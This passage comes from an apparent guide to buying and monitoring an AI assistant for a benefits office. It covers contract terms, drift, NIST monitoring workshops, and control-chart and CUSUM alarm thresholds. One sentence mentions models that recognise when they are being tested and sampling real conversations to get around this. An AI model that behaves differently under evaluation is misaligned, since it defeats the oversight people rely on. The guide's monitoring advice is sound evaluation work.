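The 30-day notice term needs exceptions for changes such as security fixes and the new savings limit, which the vendor could make at once and record. Many vendors rent their model from a larger company and may get little warning of changes themselves. They can still promise to pass on any notice within two working days and to stay on a fixed version for as long as the larger company offers it. The logs will contain personal data, so the retention period has to comply with data protection law.

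When the vendor announces an update, the office can run the 150 questions it kept back on both versions on the same day. Suppose the old version gets 135 right (90 per cent) and the new one 126 (84 per cent). The new version gets 16 questions wrong that the old one got right, and seven right that the old one got wrong. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 11 tests, so the vendor could plausibly attribute the drop to chance. The contract should specify in advance what happens after a drop, for example by requiring a larger test at the vendor's expense whenever the score falls by more than three percentage points.

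The office should also look for terms that forbid what it plans to do. Some software licences contain DeWitt clauses, which ban customers from publishing performance tests. They are named after the computer scientist David DeWitt, whose database tests in the early 1980s embarrassed Oracle. Such a clause would prevent the office from warning its neighbours about a poor assistant.

Instead of drafting everything itself, a small office can use the model contract clauses for AI that a European network of public buyers published in March 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. A large vendor may refuse the clauses if the office spends only £20,000 a year, but several offices that buy together have a better chance of getting them accepted.

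### Which public-sector gaps this closes

Public bodies complained most about lacking access to the supplier's evidence. Product tests and contract terms close much of this gap for accuracy and for differences between groups, because the public body produces its own evidence. They do little for training data, which a supplier can still withhold. Contract terms also don't help a city that gets AI through a purchasing card or an unrequested update, although its staff can still test the product.

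Five offices can share an assessor, but this only partly solves the shortage of skilled staff, because each office still needs someone who can read the report and notice, for example, that the assessor never saw the rule database. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly warned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

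A finished NIST template could reduce the work created by the number of rules if buyers accepted it in place of their own questionnaires. If buyers required both, vendors would have one more form to fill in, which would burden small vendors most. The lack of evidence about effects on citizens remains almost entirely unaddressed, because an office can't learn before buying a system whether its claimants will end up better off.

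## Measuring after deployment

The benefits office tested its assistant on questions from November, and 93.5 per cent of the answers were correct. By spring that figure may no longer be right, even if the office hasn't changed the software.

### Why a test result expires

The supplier may update the model. New groups of people may start using the assistant, or existing users may ask about new things. The government may also change the benefit rules, so answers that used to be correct become wrong.

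Engineers call many of these changes drift. In data drift, the inputs change, for example when a factory closes and hundreds of people ask about redundancy pay. In concept drift, the right answer to the same question changes, such as when the savings limit goes up.

A change in who uses the assistant can lower its overall accuracy even if it handles each language as well as before. If the share of questions in Spanish rises from a quarter, as in the test, to half, accuracy falls to 91 per cent.

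*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 people who work on machine learning systems, 70 per cent of whom had run into problems in live use. The most common problems were inaccurate or incorrect outputs. Respondents blamed drift, poor data, unusual cases and dependence on another company's model. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey panel, and more than a third of the respondents lived in Pakistan, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

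Tests before release also don't cover everything. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that modern AI systems often combine several models and interact with outside data sources and other automated systems. Security results can also become outdated because attackers keep inventing new methods. NIST (2026) argues for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems to keep them secure, and presents a supporting mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

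Even in medicine, few developers seem to plan for monitoring AI systems after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 9 per cent of the tools included a plan for post-deployment surveillance.

### What practitioners told NIST

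In April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops on monitoring. Staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts took part, including model developers, deployers and independent evaluators. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, combines what the participants said with a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories.

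| Category | Question | What the benefits office might track |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of answers that are correct |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and hours offline |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Whether claimants understand the answers |
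| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to extract personal data |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Whether staff delete logs on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether more eligible people receive benefits |

Participants complained that monitoring has no trusted standards. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Another wanted to know whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools for sale.

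Few tools or methods for monitoring AI systems have been formally evaluated in live use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, of which 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. It found no formal evaluation for 45 of these, only offline or controlled tests for 24, and an evaluation in live use for nine. Most of the untested claims came from the websites of companies that sell the tools. One vendor, Superwise, reports that its product has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, which suggests that the product is widely used but not that it catches many faults.

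Participants also lacked correct answers to compare with, because in live use nobody has worked out the right answer to each claimant's question in advance. The correct answers may arrive late or never, and Naveed and colleagues add in their 2026 review that corrective action can remove them. If a caseworker rewrites a wrong answer before sending it, a log of sent messages will not contain the mistake.

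Participants also struggled to detect drift and to decide how large a drop in performance should prompt action. Logs are hard to collect when parts of a system run on separate machines. The benefits office, for instance, might have the question on its web server, the retrieved rule in a database log and the model's settings only at the supplier. Reading logs can also invade users' privacy. Participants described monitoring as expensive and said qualified staff were hard to hire.

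Human factors made up a larger share of what workshop participants said than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. This is plausible, but the comparison is rough because the workshop shares are based on individual statements and the literature shares on whole papers.

The document records views and can't show how common any problem is. Two of the three workshops were by invitation only. NIST did not record any of them, so the quotations come from notes. The attendance figures for the separate workshops add up to 216, but the document gives a total of over 250. The literature search ended in June 2025, too early for most of the evidence about newer AI agents. The document reports repeated calls for guidance on methods but doesn't supply any, so the office has to develop its own procedure.

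### A weekly sample of real answers

Suppose the office has launched the assistant, and a caseworker checks every Spanish answer before it goes out. The office will use the 93.5 per cent from the test as the baseline for comparing later results.

Each week, the office draws 100 of the assistant's original drafts at random from its logs, at most one per conversation, and removes names and other personal details. It uses the original drafts so that the caseworker's corrections don't hide mistakes. Two other caseworkers mark the drafts with the same guide as before, and a third settles disagreements. At three minutes per draft, the two markers need ten hours in total. Using one marker would halve that time, but the results would no longer be comparable with the baseline.

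Sampling real conversations also avoids the problem of models that recognise a test, because the office picks the conversations afterwards.

The office can also track some things without marking any answers, such as the share of questions on each topic, the share in Spanish and the share the assistant refuses. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical tests that need few human-marked examples. A change in topics is a good reason to mark some extra answers on the new topic, but it doesn't show that the answers have become worse, because people may ask more about heating costs every autumn. Answers can also become wrong without any change in the questions, for example if the savings limit changes and nobody updates the rule database.

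### When to raise the alarm

A weekly score will go up and down by chance, so the office needs a rule for when to investigate. Factories have used control charts for this since the 1920s. A common rule is to investigate when a result is more than three standard deviations, or "three sigma", from the baseline. For a proportion, the lower limit is

lower limit = baseline − 3 × √(baseline × (1 − baseline) ÷ answers checked) = 0.935 − 3 × √(0.935 × 0.065 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.861

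The office therefore reviews the assistant in any week when 86 or fewer of the 100 answers are correct. If accuracy stays at 93.5 per cent, this rule would cause a false alarm only about once every 190 weeks.

With so few false alarms, the check also misses many real declines. If accuracy falls to 88 per cent, the check has only a 31 per cent chance of detecting the drop in any given week, and a 22 per cent chance of missing it four weeks in a row. An assistant that answers 2,000 questions a week would get about 110 more wrong in each of those weeks than it did before the drop.

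| Answers checked | Review if this many or fewer are correct | Chance of catching a fall to 88% | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 176 | 53% | 0.3% |
| 400 | 359 | 88% | 0.3% |

Checking 400 answers a week would take the two caseworkers 40 hours. Pooling four weeks of 100 answers gives the same 88 per cent chance with no extra marking, but only after accuracy has been low for all four weeks. If accuracy fell only last week, the three good weeks before it will hide part of the drop. The office could use both limits, the weekly one for sudden failures and the four-week one for smaller declines.

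Another way to combine weeks is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician Ewan Page proposed in 1954. The office expects 6.5 wrong answers a week at the baseline and would expect 12 at 88 per cent accuracy. It could subtract 9, roughly the midpoint, from each week's count of wrong answers and keep a running total that never goes below zero. If four weeks had 12, 11, 13 and 12 wrong answers, none would reach the 14 needed to trigger the weekly limit. The running total would be 3, 5, 9 and then 12, so an alarm set at 8 would go off in the third week.

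Small declines in accuracy still take a long time to detect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test to monitor AI model providers that passed an initial check but might get worse later. The expected delay scales with the inverse square of the drop in accuracy, so a drop half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

Raising the level at which an alarm goes off can reduce false alarms, but it can also miss more real changes. In experiments with models that predict patients' risk of disease, *KAISEN* (2026) compares several alarm levels for a CUSUM. Raising the level from four to eight standard deviations cut the number of runs with a false alarm from 11 to 3 out of 48, while the number in which the alarm caught a real change fell from 41 to 38. The average delay rose from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods. The higher level looks like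 a good choice if staff have to investigate every alarm, but less so if patients could be harmed during the delay.

The baseline is also uncertain, because the office's test result is consistent with a true accuracy of 91 per cent. If so, the weekly limit will cause a false alarm about one week in 16, and staff may start to ignore the alarms. The example in *P Chart*, a guide to statistical software, takes its baseline from 30 groups of items instead of one. The office could similarly recalculate its baseline after a few months, as long as nothing important has changed since the test.

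An overall score can also hide a decline in one language. If Spanish accuracy fell from 86 to 76 per cent and English stayed the same, the overall figure would drop only to 91 per cent, and the weekly check would detect the decline about 6 per cent of the time. A separate limit for Spanish, applied to four weeks of answers, would detect it a little under half the time. To detect it more often, the office would have to mark proportionally more Spanish answers than English ones.

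### Who acts, and what they do

Alarms are useful only if someone is required to respond to them. In the 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues, 77 per cent of respondents monitored their systems, but 40 per cent said that finding and fixing a problem took between three days and more than a week. Some complained of alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because too many alarms are false. Another 11 per cent neither monitored their systems nor reported any problems, though they might have had problems they didn't notice.

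Before launch, the office should write down the names of the people who will respond to problems with the assistant. For example, the duty manager could have one working day to decide whether to keep the assistant running, send some topics to caseworkers or take it offline. A named technician would look for the cause, and the head of the office would approve the return to normal service.

Finding the cause of a fault was the most common challenge in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, reported in 31 sources. The review divides a system into five layers, from data preparation to the application people use. It found no source that covers monitoring of all five, so a fault can start in a layer that nobody is monitoring.

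The office can start by sorting the wrong answers by topic, language, software version and retrieved rule. If nine of 15 wrong answers give last year's savings limit, the database is probably the source of the error. If there is no pattern, marking another 200 answers would help show whether accuracy has really fallen.

### Retesting after each change

Participants in NIST's workshops disagreed or were unsure about how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" For the benefits office, a weekly sample can catch many gradual declines, but it's a poor way to check whether an update has broken something. The office should retest before any planned change to the model, prompt, search, filters or rule database reaches claimants. It can run both versions on the same held-back questions, after correcting any reference answers that a new rule has made outdated.

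If the new version passes, the office will need a new baseline. A control chart shows only whether the assistant has become worse than its baseline, so repeated resets can hide a gradual decline. If four updates in a row each lower accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and the office resets the baseline every time, accuracy will fall from 93.5 to 87.5 per cent, perhaps without a single alarm. The office should therefore also keep a fixed minimum. This would also show that an assistant holding steady at 93.5 per cent is still short of the 95 per cent originally claimed.

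### Complaints, incident reports and field studies

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes three kinds of information available after release: how companies build a model into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and other effects follow. The weekly sample mostly covers use, so the office needs other sources to learn about effects.

Complaints are useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor way to estimate how often failures happen, because many people who get a wrong answer don't know it's wrong. Others don't know how to complain or think it's too much trouble. One participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

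Suppose the assistant gives 130 wrong answers a week and one affected claimant in 50 complains, so the office gets two or three complaints a week. Accuracy then falls to 88 per cent, which raises the number of wrong answers to 240 a week. In the same month, the office redesigns its website and makes the complaints form harder to find, and now only one affected claimant in 100 complains. The office still gets two or three complaints a week, although wrong answers have nearly doubled.

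An incident report describes an event in which a system caused harm or nearly did. It can show how serious an error was and how several small failures combined. For example, the assistant might give the wrong deadline, a caseworker might miss the mistake, and a claimant might lose a month's payment. The report should include the question, the answer, the software version, the retrieved rule and what the office did next. Sharing reports would let other offices check for the same fault.

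That sharing currently works poorly. Rao and colleagues found that public incident databases each use their own criteria, and participants said the field pays too much attention to incidents that make the news. Harm that affects thousands of people slightly may never be recorded as an incident.

NIST has started to work on this. It held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants and published the findings in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists areas for future work, including collecting evidence, sharing information, and dividing responsibility between developers, deployers and users. According to NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the workshop, the agency planned to begin with two strands of work, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction. The second focuses on harm to national security and public safety,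 so it may offer little help with errors such as a wrong answer about housing benefit.

A field study examines how people use a system and what happens to them afterwards. The office could ask permission to follow 150 people's claims after they received correct answers about a deadline. If 30 of them missed the deadline anyway, the answers may be too hard to understand or come too late. The weekly sample would not show this problem, because caseworkers would mark all 150 answers correct.

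Field studies are slow. A participant in NIST's workshops said that months can pass before an organisation approves even a study exempt from the rules on research with human subjects. By then, the supplier may have replaced the model. The office can reduce the delay by getting a standing study approved before launch and repeating the study every year.

### Gaps that remain open

The procedure deals best with the lack of correct answers, because caseworkers can work out the answers for a small sample. This works less well when a system's task has no clear right answer, such as drafting letters. The procedure can detect large declines within a few weeks, but it is much worse at detecting small ones or those that affect only a small group of claimants.

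It doesn't supply the trusted standards that participants asked for, so two offices' monitoring results may still not be comparable. In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, nine sources reported a lack of monitoring standards as a problem, and only two did anything to address it.

Monitoring also takes considerable staff time. Marking alone takes ten hours a week, more than a quarter of a full-time job, and someone still has to understand the control limit and investigate the alarms. Several offices using the same assistant could share the analysis, but each would have to sample its own claimants' questions.

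Removing names makes the marking less intrusive, but a message about an unusual illness or family dispute can still identify someone. Fragmented logs remain a problem if the contract doesn't give the office access to the supplier's records.

Some uses of AI don't appear in the office's logs. Participants told NIST that employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts even when their employer provides an approved tool. For example, a caseworker might paste a claimant's question into a chatbot on a personal account and send the answer by email.
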